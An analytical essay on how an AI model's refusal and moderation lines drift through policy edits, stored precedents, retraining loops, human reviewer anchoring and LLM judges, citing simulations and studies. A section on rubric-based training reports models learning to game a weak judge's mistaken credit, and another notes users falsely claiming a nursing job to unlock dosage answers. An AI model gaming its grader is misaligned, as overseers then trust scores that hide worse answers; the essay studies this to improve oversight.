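English judges were already repeating that "hard cases make bad law" in the early nineteenth century. *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?* (Shahshahani, 2021) gives a modern example. Cindy Lee Garcia answered a casting call for what she thought was an adventure film. The makers later dubbed over her lines with an insult to the prophet Muhammad, and she received death threats. She asked a court to order the trailer off YouTube, arguing that she owned the copyright in her brief performance. The law was clearly against her, for the sensible reason that films would become unmanageable if everyone who worked on them were an author. A panel of judges ruled for her anyway, but a larger panel of the same court later reversed the decision.

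Shahshahani distinguishes three things people might mean by a hard case. The case may involve a special hardship, meaning a relevant fact that the rule can't take into account. Its outcome may be unusually important. Or it may fall close to the line the rule draws. He then builds a mathematical model of how each affects the rule.

For the dosage question, let $x_1$ be how dangerous the requested information is and $x_2$ how good the user's reason is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Ideally, the assistant would answer whenever the reason outweighs the danger ($x_2 > x_1$). But nobody can verify the reason, so the written rule can only restrict requests whose danger is above some threshold $r$. If all combinations of danger and reason are equally common, the best threshold is one half.

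The decision-maker wants a good rule and also wants to get the present case right:

$U = -\,|r - \tfrac{1}{2}| + e \cdot \mathbf{1}\{d = d^*\}$

The first term is the penalty for moving the line away from its best position. The second is a bonus of size *e* if the decision *d* matches the right decision for this case, *d\**. A larger *e* means the outcome of this case matters more.

Suppose the nurse's question has a danger of 0.6 and her reason scores 0.9. She ought to get an answer, but the line is at 0.5, so she doesn't. The decision-maker can keep the line, get her case wrong and score 0, or raise the line to 0.6 and score *e* − 0.1. He raises it if *e* is greater than 0.1. If her question had a danger of 0.8, he would have to raise the line by 0.3 and would do so only if *e* were greater than 0.3.

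In Shahshahani's main results, no case distorts a rule that can take account of every relevant fact, however important or close the case is. If the rule can't do that, important cases are more likely to distort it than unimportant ones, and close cases more likely than clear ones. But a close case that distorts the rule moves the line only a little. The worst rules come from cases well beyond the line that someone felt were too important to lose.

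If *e* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to one half, a random case moves the line by 1/48 on average, or about two points on a scale of 100. In Shahshahani's model, those moves tighten the rule as often as they loosen it. If only refused users could complain, the average move would be the same size, but every move would loosen the rule.

The model rests on two assumptions: the decision-maker knows the best rule, and nobody can change a rule once a case has set it. The second assumption fits a court of final appeal better than a company that can edit its policy next week. No data support the size of the effect. The model is useful because it shows that a well-informed, well-meaning person can still write a worse rule just because he cares about the person in front of him.

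Shahshahani also considers campaigning lawyers, who choose cases for the rule they might produce. These lawyers improve the law on average, even if their goals are extreme, as long as they have only modest control over which case reaches the court. They avoid cases that would produce a rule they consider bad, and many of those rules would have been bad by anyone's standards. With too much control, a lawyer with extreme goals can wait for the perfect case and do more harm than good. Something similar might happen at a company if product staff or outside groups choose which complaints to bring to the policy team.

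### What the nurse's exception lets through

The judges in Shahshahani's model can't mention the hidden fact in their rule. The policy writer mentioned it when he made an exception for health professionals, but the assistant sees only what users write about themselves. Suppose the assistant had been refusing 1,000 questions about dangerous doses each month.

| Who was asking | Refused before | Answered under the exception |
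|---|---|---|
| Health professionals who mention their job | 90 | 90 |
| Health professionals who don't mention it | 210 | 0 |
| People looking after a relative | 150 | 50 |
| People who falsely claim a medical job | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 540 | 0 |

The assistant now answers 150 more questions, and 90 of them come from the people the writer had in mind. It still refuses 70 percent of health professionals, because most people don't state their occupation when they ask.

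The 50 relatives get answers because the model interprets "health professional" broadly when someone describes giving medicines every day. That may well be a good result, since a daughter who manages her father's tablets has much the same need as the nurse. But nobody at the company decided it, and a later model might interpret the phrase more narrowly and refuse her.

The 10 false claims are the most worrying, since some of the people making them may intend to harm themselves or someone else. The number of false claims is also the least stable. If users tell one another that mentioning a nursing job works, and false claims rise to 60 a month, the assistant answers 200 questions and only 45 percent of the answers go to health professionals, even though the wording of the exception has not changed.

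Reading all 1,000 questions might have led the writer to a different rule. He could have let the assistant tell anyone the maximum dose printed on the packet and what to do after an accidental double dose, and kept the restriction only for messages that showed signs of intent to cause harm. That would help the nurse, her 210 silent colleagues and most of the relatives, and nobody would gain by lying about their job. It would still have risks, because people don't always reveal what they intend. But a writer who starts from one sympathetic nurse is unlikely to think of this rule, because her profession was what stood out most in her message.

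### When the policy text is the prompt

If the model reads the policy in its prompt, the nurse's exception takes effect at once. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-as-Prompt* that this also removes a safeguard. When reviewers label thousands of examples for retraining, some of their misreadings of a badly worded sentence cancel out. A model that works from the prompt has no such labels to reduce the effect of a poor phrase.

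Palla and colleagues at the music company Spotify tested how much a policy's wording matters. Moderators had labelled 2,115 requests that users typed to create playlists as either acceptable or violating a particular rule, such as those on hate or self-harm. The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, several versions of the same policy. They changed the punctuation, added bullet points, and shortened or lengthened the text, while trying to keep the meaning the same.

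The version with bullet points and sections produced the most accurate decisions, and the wordy version produced the least accurate. Accuracy was 78.9 percent for the version with altered punctuation and 79.0 percent for the shortened one, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the model decided some individual requests differently under those two versions.

Two prompts with similar accuracy can still decide many cases differently. If each is right about 79 cases in 100, they might make the same 21 mistakes, or they might make entirely different ones and disagree on 42 cases. A manager who compared only the accuracy figures might approve a tidier layout without knowing that it changed what some users may ask for. Newer and larger models may be less sensitive to layout, but a company has to compare individual decisions to find out.

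Adding facts and examples to the policy improved accuracy on average, though by different amounts for different categories. The experiment makes it harder to say which edits count as a change of policy, but it doesn't suggest that companies should stop clarifying their rules. Palla and colleagues note that recording every small edit would be a burden, while recording too few would make it hard to trace how enforcement changed. When a decision goes wrong, staff may also be unable to tell whether the wording or how the model interpreted it caused the error.

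Policy experts may also gradually begin to favour rules that a model can apply easily over rules that fit the purpose. For example, a model can check "the user states a medical occupation" much more easily than "the user has a good reason to ask". If a writer chooses the first rule because it scores better in tests, the model's abilities have influenced what the company permits.

### Ambiguous specifications

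Some edits are meant only to remove ambiguity. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to choose between two values, and gave them to twelve leading models. The models disagreed substantially in over 70,000 scenarios. These disagreements often pointed to contradictions or gaps in the developers' specifications, so they can help a company find wording that needs attention.

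In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) borrow two remedies for ambiguous rules from the law. The first is to rewrite the rule until different interpreters apply it in the same way, much as a government agency issues detailed regulations under a vague statute. The second is to keep the rule as written and add instructions for reading it, like the principles courts use to interpret statutes. The researchers tested both on 5,000 scenarios from a collection of real chatbot conversations, and both made the interpreters' judgements more consistent.

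Consistent interpretation helps people who rely on a rule, but it can depart from what the rule's writer intended. Suppose the writer meant "health professional" to include a carer employed to give medicines at home, but only half the interpreters include her. Replacing the phrase with "licensed doctor, nurse or pharmacist" would bring nearly all of them into agreement, but it would also exclude the carer. Choosing wording for the agreement it produces may narrow the rule without anyone having considered whether carers should get an answer, and the edit would appear in the records as a clarification.

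### How far a stored precedent reaches

The company could store the nurse's case as a precedent instead of editing the policy. Suppose its system finds the five stored cases most similar to each new request and follows the majority. When her case is among the five, it decides the outcome only if the other four are split two against two.

A precedent's influence depends on how many other cases the company has stored. If the company has 100 precedents on medicines, each is among the five nearest for 5 percent of new requests on average. If it has only 20, each is among the five nearest for 25 percent. The first few decisions on a new subject therefore have the most influence, even though the company made them when it knew least about the subject.

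Even a large number of precedents can leave most new cases open if cases differ in many respects. Schauer and Zeckhauser tested this in a simulation, assuming that a past decision settles a new case only if the new one is at least as bad in every respect as a case that somebody lost, or at least as good in every respect as one that somebody won. With 100 past decisions, less than 2 percent of new cases remained open when cases differed in a single respect, over 20 percent when they differed in two, almost 50 percent with three, and practically all with ten.

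Requests to an AI assistant differ in far more than ten ways. The nurse's message has a medicine, a dose, a patient, a stated job, a degree of urgency and a tone, and a new request will match it in only some of these. So the system has to give some differences more weight than others before it can classify two cases as similar.

Sherwin's essay explains why this is a question of policy. She imagines a dispute over whether a cave belongs to the owner of the land above it or the owner of its entrance. Earlier courts have given underground minerals to the owner of the land above. A judge might reason that a cave is like a mineral deposit because both are underground, but that likeness matters only if there is a good reason for a rule that gives everything underground to the same person.

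Software that compares requests also contains a rule of this kind, although nobody has written it down. One version may place the nurse's question next to others from medical staff, and another may place it next to others about overdoses. If engineers replace the first version with the second, perhaps because it runs faster, the same stored decisions will produce different answers for new users.

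## What happens over many rounds of retraining

A company that retrains its model every month goes through the loop twelve times a year. Each new model produces the suggestions and helps choose the cases for the next round of labels, so a small shift in the labels in one round can affect every later round. Whether these shifts fade, level off or keep adding up depends largely on how independent the reviewers remain of the model.

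### Three pushes in one formula

The following model is a simplified illustration with invented numbers. Let *L* be the model's line and *r* the line reviewers would apply on their own. Reviewers see the model's answer first and give it a weight *w*, which runs from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they always copy it. Let *b* be a steady push in one direction, such as the one that arises when only restricted users can appeal. After each round of retraining, the line is

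$L_{\text{new}} = wL + (1-w)\,r + b$

The weighted average has some justification. If reviewers copy the suggestion in a share *w* of cases, and cases are spread evenly over the severity scale, the line given by the smooth curve in the padlock example falls at that average.

Suppose first that *b* is zero, the model's line is at 60, the reviewers would put it at 50, and *w* is 0.8. Retraining moves the line to 58, then 56.4, then 55.1. Each round removes a fifth of the remaining gap, so it takes 11 rounds to bring the line within a point of where the reviewers want it. Without suggestions, one round would be enough. Here anchoring only slows the correction. (A more flexible model might not move at all, because four-fifths of the labels between 50 and 60 would repeat its own answer.)

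Now add a push of *b* = 0.5. The line stops moving when the reviewers pull it down by as much as the push raises it, which happens at

$L - r = \dfrac{b}{1-w} = \dfrac{0.5}{0.2} = 2.5$

Without anchoring, the same push in each round would leave the line only half a point above the reviewers' own. Anchoring makes the push's lasting effect five times as large.

So far the reviewers' own line has stayed fixed. But people who see a model's answers all day may come to regard its line as normal. Suppose they move a share *c* = 0.1 of the way towards it each round. The gap then settles at

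$L - r = \dfrac{b}{1-w+c} = \dfrac{0.5}{0.3} \approx 1.67$

The gap is smaller than before, but both lines keep rising by *c* times the gap, or about 0.17 points a round. The table shows all three situations, each starting at 60 with *b* fixed at 0.5.

| Rounds | Model's line, no anchoring | Model's line, anchored reviewers with a fixed standard | Model's line, reviewers who follow it | Those reviewers' own line |
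|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 6 | 60.5 | 61.8 | 62.0 | 60.5 |
| 12 | 60.5 | 62.3 | 63.1 | 61.5 |
| 24 | 60.5 | 62.5 | 65.1 | 63.4 |
| 36 | 60.5 | 62.5 | 67.1 | 65.4 |

With monthly retraining, a request that scores 66 goes from restricted to allowed within three years. Yet if cases are spread evenly from 0 to 100, then after two years and again after three, reviewers who judged blind would disagree with the model on about 1.7 percent of cases, and reviewers who saw its suggestions would overrule about 0.3 percent. A manager who tracked either figure would conclude that nothing was changing, because both figures measure the gap between the model and its reviewers, not how far both have moved from the written policy.

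Reviewers who follow the model also make part of its old mistakes permanent. With no steady push, a model at 60 and reviewers at 50 meet at 53.3 instead of 50, so a third of the original error survives. If *b* instead varies at random from round to round, averaging zero with a typical size of one point, the level where the two lines settle moves about 2 points from its start in 36 rounds and about 4 points in 144.

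In practice, the line wouldn't keep rising at a constant rate. A more permissive model would eventually produce answers bad enough to cause complaints or a news story, which would create pressure to lower the line. But that might happen only after the line had risen a long way, and the correction would be a response to a notorious case, which is a poor basis for a rule.

### A stable line in the wrong place

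*Performative Prediction* (2020) gives a general theory of models that change the data they later receive. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a navigation app that slows a quiet road by sending everyone down it. If engineers retrain the app on the new traffic, it sends the drivers somewhere else and the traffic changes again.

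Let $D(\theta)$ be the data that arise when a model with settings $\theta$ is in use. Researchers distinguish two goals for retraining:

$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta_{\text{stable}})) \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta))$

A stable model has the lowest average error of any model on the data it produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest average error when each model is tested on the data it would produce. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that neither property implies the other in general. Stability is much easier to check, because engineers only need to retrain one model and see whether it changes.

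In the illustration with fixed reviewers at 60, a line at 62.5 is stable. The company retrains, gets 62.5 again and may conclude that the model has learned the policy. The optimal model can also be wrong, because the theory measures error against labels that the model helped to produce. If reviewers copied every suggestion, any line would be both stable and optimal, with a measured error of zero.

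Retraining may also fail to settle. *Performative Prediction* proves that retraining converges to a single stable model if the error measure is well behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. In a simple example that breaks these conditions, retraining jumps between 1 and 0 forever, although the best setting is one half. A company could get a similar result by retraining only on the latest complaints. If a refusal line at 65 draws complaints about harmful answers, the next model's line moves to 55. The new line then draws complaints about refusals, and the line moves back to 65.

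The basic theory assumes that the world responds only to the current model. Reviewers who gradually adopt a model's standard break this assumption, because their judgement depends on all the models they have worked with. Researchers have extended the theory to include the influence of past models, but to use the extended version, a company would need to know how quickly its reviewers adapt.

### False alarms in intensive care

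In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish loops in which a decision determines which cases enter the training data from loops in which it changes the outcome that is later recorded. A review queue can contain both, because the model helps select the cases and its suggestion can change the label. They also point out that feedback can reduce a bias as well as reinforce it, as in the illustration when *b* is zero and the reviewers' standard does not change.

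The most detailed simulation of a model that changes its own labels comes from medicine. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues used records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital to study models that predict whether a patient will die within the next 48 hours. The researchers trained the first version on records from 1996 to 1998, then updated it every year until 2019 and tested each version on the following year's patients.

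Adam and colleagues imagined doctors acting on a model's predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may switch from treatment to palliative care, which relieves suffering without trying to cure. The patient then dies, so the prediction looks correct in the record, and the next model is trained on that record. The researchers simulated this by taking real records and changing "survived" to "died" wherever a model had wrongly predicted death.

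Wrongly predicting that a patient will survive doesn't alter the record in the same way, because a patient who would have died despite treatment still dies. The loop therefore pushes errors in one direction. A review queue is less one-sided, since reviewers can copy a wrong "allow" as easily as a wrong "restrict", but it could still become biased if people mostly appeal one kind of decision or if reviewers share a leaning.

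In most of the experiments, every false alarm changed a label, as if the model made all the decisions alone. Adam and colleagues call this a worst case, and it is far harsher than a queue where people overrule some of the model's suggestions. So the results are better evidence for which design choices matter than for how fast a real system would get worse.

The first choice was the threshold for predicting death. Engineers often pick the threshold with the best F1 score on existing data, which here gave false alarms for 19 percent of the patients who would have survived. Adam and colleagues compared it with a more cautious threshold that gave false alarms for 9 percent. The cautious version started with a lower F1 score, but after 2002 it was better on average at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived, and by the end its F1 score was also higher. A threshold that gives the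 best results at launch can therefore be a bad choice for a system that will be retrained on data its own predictions have influenced.

Random corrections let only some of the false alarms change the record. A model with a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, half of whose errors spread, added about as many wrong labels in its first update as a model with a rate of 10 percent whose errors all spread, but it deteriorated considerably less. A stricter threshold removes only the false alarms close to the threshold, while the random corrections also removed some that the model was confident about. This is a reason for review teams to check some of the model's confident decisions as well as the uncertain ones that usually fill their queues.

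Model size mattered when false alarms were common. Adam and colleagues compared five models, from a simple formula to a network with four hidden layers. When nothing corrupted the labels, the largest network did better than the simple formula once it had enough data. With the loop in place and an initial false-alarm rate of 20 percent, the largest network got worse much faster because it could fit the wrong labels more closely. At 10 percent, size made no clear difference. Standard techniques that stop a network from fitting individual labels too closely slowed the decline substantially. These networks were tiny by current standards, so the result is only a weak guide to language models, though language models can certainly learn a pattern of wrong labels.

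Many small updates to the model did clearly more harm than a few large ones when the engineers trained only on the most recent records, but no more harm when they kept all the data. Suppose a company starts with 10,000 clean labels and adds 1,000 a month, of which 10 percent are wrong. After ten months, 5 percent of its full collection is wrong. If it keeps only the latest 10,000 labels, 10 percent are wrong and none of the original clean labels remain. Keeping old labels slows drift, though for the same reason it can also slow a deliberate change of policy.

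Hospitals often test a model in a silent trial, in which doctors don't see its predictions. Such a trial can measure the model's accuracy, but it can't reveal this loop because the hidden predictions don't affect treatment. Testing an AI moderator on past decisions has the same limitation. Records collected once the model is in use don't help either, because they can make the model seem to improve while it gets worse.

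Several remedies partly worked. On the hospital data, discarding every new record for which the model had predicted death, rightly or wrongly, worked best. A method that gave less weight to records that conflicted with a small set of clean ones came second, but it needed a lot of computing power and slowed learning when there was no feedback loop to correct. Adjusting for the known false-alarm rate helped somewhat less but needed almost no extra computing power, so Adam and colleagues recommend it.

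Attempts to find the individual wrong labels mostly failed. On a separate set of credit records, none of three methods found the labels corrupted by the loop more often than chance. The model had made these mistakes by following its own pattern, so they didn't stand out from similar cases as random mistakes tend to.

A company could copy the most successful remedy by leaving out every case the model had restricted, but it would also lose the reviewers' corrections of wrongful restrictions. Adam and colleagues suggest another approach for when the true outcome can't be observed. Doctors give their opinions of a few randomly chosen patients before seeing the model's prediction and again immediately afterwards, and the difference shows how much the prediction changed their opinions.

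### Doctors with less trust in the model

A worst case with no human judgement shows little about how much a sceptical person helps. The same team had tested this two years earlier on the same hospital's records. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated doctors who always followed the model's prediction, and doctors who followed it between 50 and 90 percent of the time and otherwise used their own judgement.

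When simulated doctors always followed the model, its false-alarm rate grew uncontrollably as the updates continued. When they trusted it less, the rate grew more slowly. The doctors' own accuracy made surprisingly little difference, and the model's rate followed much the same path whether they raised false alarms for 1 percent of surviving patients or 20 percent. So reviewers may not need to be better than the model to slow a feedback loop, as long as their mistakes differ from the model's.

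In another version, the simulated doctors trusted the model less as its false-alarm rate rose. This slowed the loop for one type of model but not for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The forest's threshold rose quickly with each update, so its false-alarm rate on the original records fell and the doctors had no reason to trust it less. Real reviewers would be in a worse position because they would have to calculate the rate from labels the model had influenced, not from the clean records used in the simulation.

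The work also shows that a common measure can miss the problem. Engineers often summarise a classifier by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. In one experiment with a simple model, the AUC stayed stable over 50 updates while the false-alarm rate kept climbing. The model still ranked patients in roughly the right order, but its threshold had moved.

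Stopping updates only partly solves the problem. In another of the 2020 experiments, a model that was not updated after 1997 did better than one that learned from corrupted records, but much worse than one that learned from clean records. The people running a review queue face a similar choice between a model that falls behind new slang and new kinds of request and one that learns to repeat its own mistakes.

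### How many independent labels are enough

Fresh human labels pull a model back towards the human standard, and Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how far a bias can grow for a given supply of them. In their set-up, each round adds *m* new labels from people and *k* from the current model, and engineers retrain on everything collected so far. Let $\delta$ be the largest amount by which a newly trained model's bias can differ from the bias in its training data. However many rounds follow, the total bias is at most

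$\dfrac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$

Suppose a company adds 1,000 human labels and 4,000 model labels each month. The ratio of total labels to human labels is 5,000 / 1,000 = 5. If each new model restricts at most half a percentage point more or less than its training data would imply, the total shift cannot exceed 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 points. The earlier formula, *b* / (1 − *w*), gives the same limit if *w* is now the share of labels that come from the model.

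The guarantee holds only if the human labels are independent of the model and follow a fixed standard. An approval click isn't independent if the reviewer could already see the model's answer, since Schroeder and colleagues found that annotators' labels moved strongly towards the suggestions they saw. If reviewers copied the model's answer on 600 of those 1,000 cases, only 400 of the 5,000 labels would be independent, which would make the ratio 12.5 and raise the limit from 2.5 points to 6.25. If the reviewers' own standard follows the model, as in the last columns of the table, there is no fixed limit.

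Taori and Hashimoto call a training method "uniformly faithful" if its models reproduce the bias of their training data to within $\delta$. Their limit on bias amplification also requires that the mix of incoming cases stay the same and that $\delta$ not grow as the data increase. Many models are far from faithful. Suppose reviewers restrict 60 percent of a group of requests that look alike to the model. A model that always gives the likelier answer restricts all of them. If half of the next batch of labels for such requests comes from reviewers and half from the model, 80 percent of the labels will be "restrict".

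A model that restricted a random 60 percent would preserve the original proportion, and Taori and Hashimoto found that models that behave this way are more stable. But users would reasonably object to an assistant that randomly answered a question for one person and refused it for the next. A written policy is supposed to give like cases the same answer, and this consistency turns a narrow majority into a uniform rule.

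The experiments covered images and text, not moderation. On a set of pictures where half showed dogs, an image classifier's share of "dog" answers rose by only 0.8 percentage points when 80 percent of new labels came from the model, and by 0.3 points when 50 percent did. The classifier also became more accurate overall because it had more data, so a team that watched only accuracy would have missed the growing bias.

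The results were much worse in a second experiment, in which the model had to describe who was doing what in a photograph. For activities such as cooking, in which most of the people were women, women appeared in 70 percent of the pictures, but the first model answered "female" for 90 percent. Because $\delta$ was already so large, the formula allowed that share to reach 100 percent. After 16 rounds, it was 97 percent when the model supplied 80 percent of the labels and 95 percent when it supplied half. For activities in which most of the people were men, the model came to answer "male" more often. In the same way, a rule could become stricter on subjects where reviewers usually restrict and, at the same time, more permissive on subjects where they usually allow.

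The limit failed for a small language model that always searched for the most probable text. Its outputs averaged 2.5 quotation marks at first and 5.7 after the last round, more than the formula allowed. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since such a model isn't faithful in the required sense. But a company would have to measure how its own model behaves before relying on the formula.

### One decision that returns as many

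The formula and the simulations count labels, but in practice a single decision can also return in several forms. Suppose a reviewer allows the padlock request, an AI system summarises her decision for the policy team, somebody copies the summary into a guidance note, and the note appears in the next model's prompt. The model then receives several sources in favour of allowing such requests, all based on one reviewer's decision.

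If a reviewer is right 75 percent of the time and both answers are equally likely beforehand, her "allow" gives odds of 3 to 1 that the request is acceptable. If four independent reviewers all say "allow", the odds rise to 81 to 1, a probability of almost 99 percent. Four copies of one reviewer's decision should still leave the probability at 75 percent.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, tested whether language models can distinguish new evidence from repeated reports. They gave two small models invented reports on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a valve was open. The prompts stated which reports contained a new observation and which only passed on an earlier one. After ordinary training on the task, eight repeated reports with no new evidence still moved the models' answers by about one unit of log-odds, enough to shift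 a probability from 50 percent to 73 or 27 percent, depending on the direction.

The researchers then trained the models to give the same answer whenever the underlying observations were the same. This cut the movement by about 90 percent, and the models still responded to new evidence. In another simulation, a model's confidence determined how many people repeated its report back to it. The extra training also reduced the resulting drift.

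These models have about 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems have, and the simulation used a formula in place of people. The prompts also correctly stated where every report came from. A company's guidance notes and stored precedents often lack that information, and without it even a well-trained model would have no basis for judging where they came from. Recording the original decision behind each note is easy when someone writes the note but may be impossible later.

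### When models do the grading

Developers increasingly use one language model as a judge to score another's answers against a list of criteria, or rubric. The scores can replace human labels in training, as Claude's rankings do at Anthropic. This avoids human reviewers' fatigue and uneven standards, but the model being trained can learn whatever the judge mistakenly rewards.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured how this develops. They trained a small language model on medical and science questions and had another model judge whether each answer met the criteria for its question. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a weak and cheap model, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three much better models from different companies graded the same answers, but their grades did not affect training.

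Under the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score soon levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the judge had newly started to credit and measured how often all three panel members rejected the credit. In medicine, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent during training, and in science from 63 to 75 percent. Late in training, the model was therefore mostly learning to earn credit that the judge gave by mistake. On a separate medical benchmark, the model lost a quarter of its earlier improvement.

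The stronger judge did much better. The panel rejected between 15 and 28 percent of its new credits, and the share didn't rise during training. But the two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, read things into answers that weren't there, or accepted something on roughly the right topic. A rule such as "refuse the instructions and suggest a locksmith" has two parts, so a judge that credits partial answers would pass a reply that suggested a locksmith but also gave the instructions.

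A stronger judge doesn't fix a bad rubric. Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate and less relevant. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a starker case from simulated medical consultations, where training on a total rubric score raised the coverage of recommended points by five percentage points but lowered the appropriateness of the answers by 28, to less than half of its starting level. A judge from the same model family as the training judge detected only part of the damage.

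A judge's fixed bias looks different over time from a model's growing exploitation of it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading a model every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. If the training judge is always 5 points too generous, its curve is 5 points higher throughout, so a constant bias can't explain a training score that rises while the stronger judge's score falls. The comparison works because the stronger judge isn't used in training. In the illustration at the start, the reviewers' line moved along with the model's, so the gap between them gave no such warning.

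Judges can also cause drift when nobody retrains anything. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) argues that a judge becomes part of the system as soon as a team uses its scores to choose between versions. In its hypothetical example, software writes up a doctor's visit but leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the rubric doesn't mention follow-up instructions, the note passes, and a team that keeps the highest-scoring prompt may make such omissions more common. Adding the missing criterion might not be enough, because in one study the paper cites, judges could barely tell a complete note from one with a fact removed.

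The same selection can move the line between what an assistant answers and what it refuses. Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of an assistant's wrongful refusals but only half of its harmful answers. Version A makes 40 mistakes of each kind, and version B makes 20 wrongful refusals and gives 70 harmful answers. The judge counts 56 mistakes for A and 53 for B, so the team releases B, even though B actually makes 90 mistakes and A makes 80. Under this judge, a version can give up to 1.8 extra harmful answers for each wrongful refusal it removes without scoring worse. If the team repeats the comparison every month, it will keep choosing more permissive versions as long as such trades are available.

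The judge's instructions are also part of the policy. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial note-writing systems in which changing only these instructions raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3 to 79 percent. An engineer who rewords such a prompt could change what a generation of models learns to treat as acceptable, without changing the written policy or any human label.

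People can still find problems that don't show up in the scores. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which an LLM judge decides whether to show, revise or drop short texts that explain why a user might like a recommended item. Each week, people label about 300 of these texts, including some that the judge dropped. These reviews repeatedly found kinds of failure that the agreement score between people and the judge had not revealed, in some cases because the rubric had no criterion for them.

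## How drift can be detected and limited

Suppose a company finds that its line on break-in requests has moved from 60 to 63 in two years without anyone deciding to move it. That is drift, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. Reviewers who have read thousands of real requests may know things about locks and tenants that the policy writers didn't. The company has to work out whether the new position is better before moving the line back.

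### Better by whose standard

The company can't settle this using the reviewers' current labels, because those labels have drifted too. It could go by what the policy's writers intended, ask a new panel of experts, or ask the people the rule affects.

In an invented case, a woman writes that her landlord changed the lock on her flat while she was at work, and asks how to open it. The request scores 62, so the assistant would have refused two years ago but now helps. The people who wrote the rule wanted to stop anyone getting into property without permission, and the owner has clearly withdrawn permission, so the new threshold is wrong by their intention. A panel of housing lawyers and locksmiths might well disagree, since in many places a landlord may not lock a tenant out without a court order. Among the people affected, locked-out tenants want the instructions, but a woman who changed her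 locks to keep out a violent former partner wants the assistant to refuse, because he could send the same message. A survey of users would probably miss her, since she isn't the one asking.

Each standard has a weakness. The people who wrote the rules may never have thought about lockouts, and if someone asks them two years later, they may give the answer they are used to seeing from the model. Outside experts haven't picked up the model's habits, but the psychiatrists who scored chatbot replies disagreed so much that the choice of panel could determine the answer. If the company asks the people affected, it must first decide who they are and how much each group's view should count.

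A company should probably write down what a rule's authors intend, with examples, when they make the rule, then measure drift against that record and consult experts and affected people about whether to keep the new line. Drift is movement away from a decision, so the company can't detect it without a fixed record of that decision. If the company then prefers the new line of 63, a named person should approve it and change the text, and the line becomes policy from that day. A company that instead accepts whatever its reviewers now think will approve any drift, good or bad.

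### Reading a random sample

A random sample of all traffic includes requests that nobody reported or escalated. It can therefore reveal the model's confident mistakes, and harmful answers that the user was happy to get. It takes a lot of reading, because mistakes are rare. To notice a change in the share of requests that the model wrongly restricts, from $p_1$ in one period to $p_2$ in another, the company has to read about

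$n = \dfrac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$

cases in each period. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of noticing a real change.

| Rise the company wants to notice | Cases to read in each period |
|---|---|
| From 2 to 4 percent of all requests | about 1,100 |
| From 2 to 3 percent of all requests | about 3,800 |
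| From 2 to 2.5 percent of all requests | about 13,800 |
| From 20 to 30 percent of restricted requests | about 290 |

Reading 3,800 cases at two minutes each takes about 127 hours. The figure for restricted requests is for the same rise from 2 to 3 percent, at a company that consistently restricts a tenth of its traffic. Checking only those requests cuts the reading time by a factor of about 13, but reviewers can't find harmful answers that way, because those are all in the other nine-tenths.

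These numbers hold only if the people reading the sample make no mistakes. If they miss a tenth of the wrongful restrictions and wrongly object to 1 percent of everything else, the company needs about 6,200 cases instead of 3,800. Rare subjects are a bigger problem, because if one request in 10,000 is about opening a lock, a sample of 3,800 will usually contain none. Reading the sample also intrudes on users' privacy, since most of it consists of ordinary conversations that they had no reason to think anyone would read.

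A company can send extra cases on rare subjects to review, provided it logs every case's chance of being selected and weights the results accordingly. Without the log, it couldn't tell whether a higher error rate came from the model or from a queue with more borderline cases. Recording the chance is easy, but the software has to do it when it selects the case, because engineers may not be able to reconstruct the figure after the selection rules change.

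### Hiding the model's answer

Blind review limits drift as well as revealing it. In the earlier illustration, reviewers gave the model's suggestion a weight of 0.8, a steady push added half a point in each round of retraining, and the line settled 2.5 points too high. Suppose the company now hides the suggestion on a random quarter of the cases it trains on. The weight on those cases is zero, so the average weight becomes

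$0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0 = 0.6$

and the settled error becomes

$\dfrac{0.5}{1-0.6} = 1.25$

points, half of what it was. If half the labels were blind, the error would be 0.83 points, and if all were, it would be 0.5. The first quarter therefore achieves more than the remaining three-quarters together. It also speeds up corrections. A line that starts ten points from where reviewers want it, with no steady push, comes within one point after 5 rounds instead of 11.

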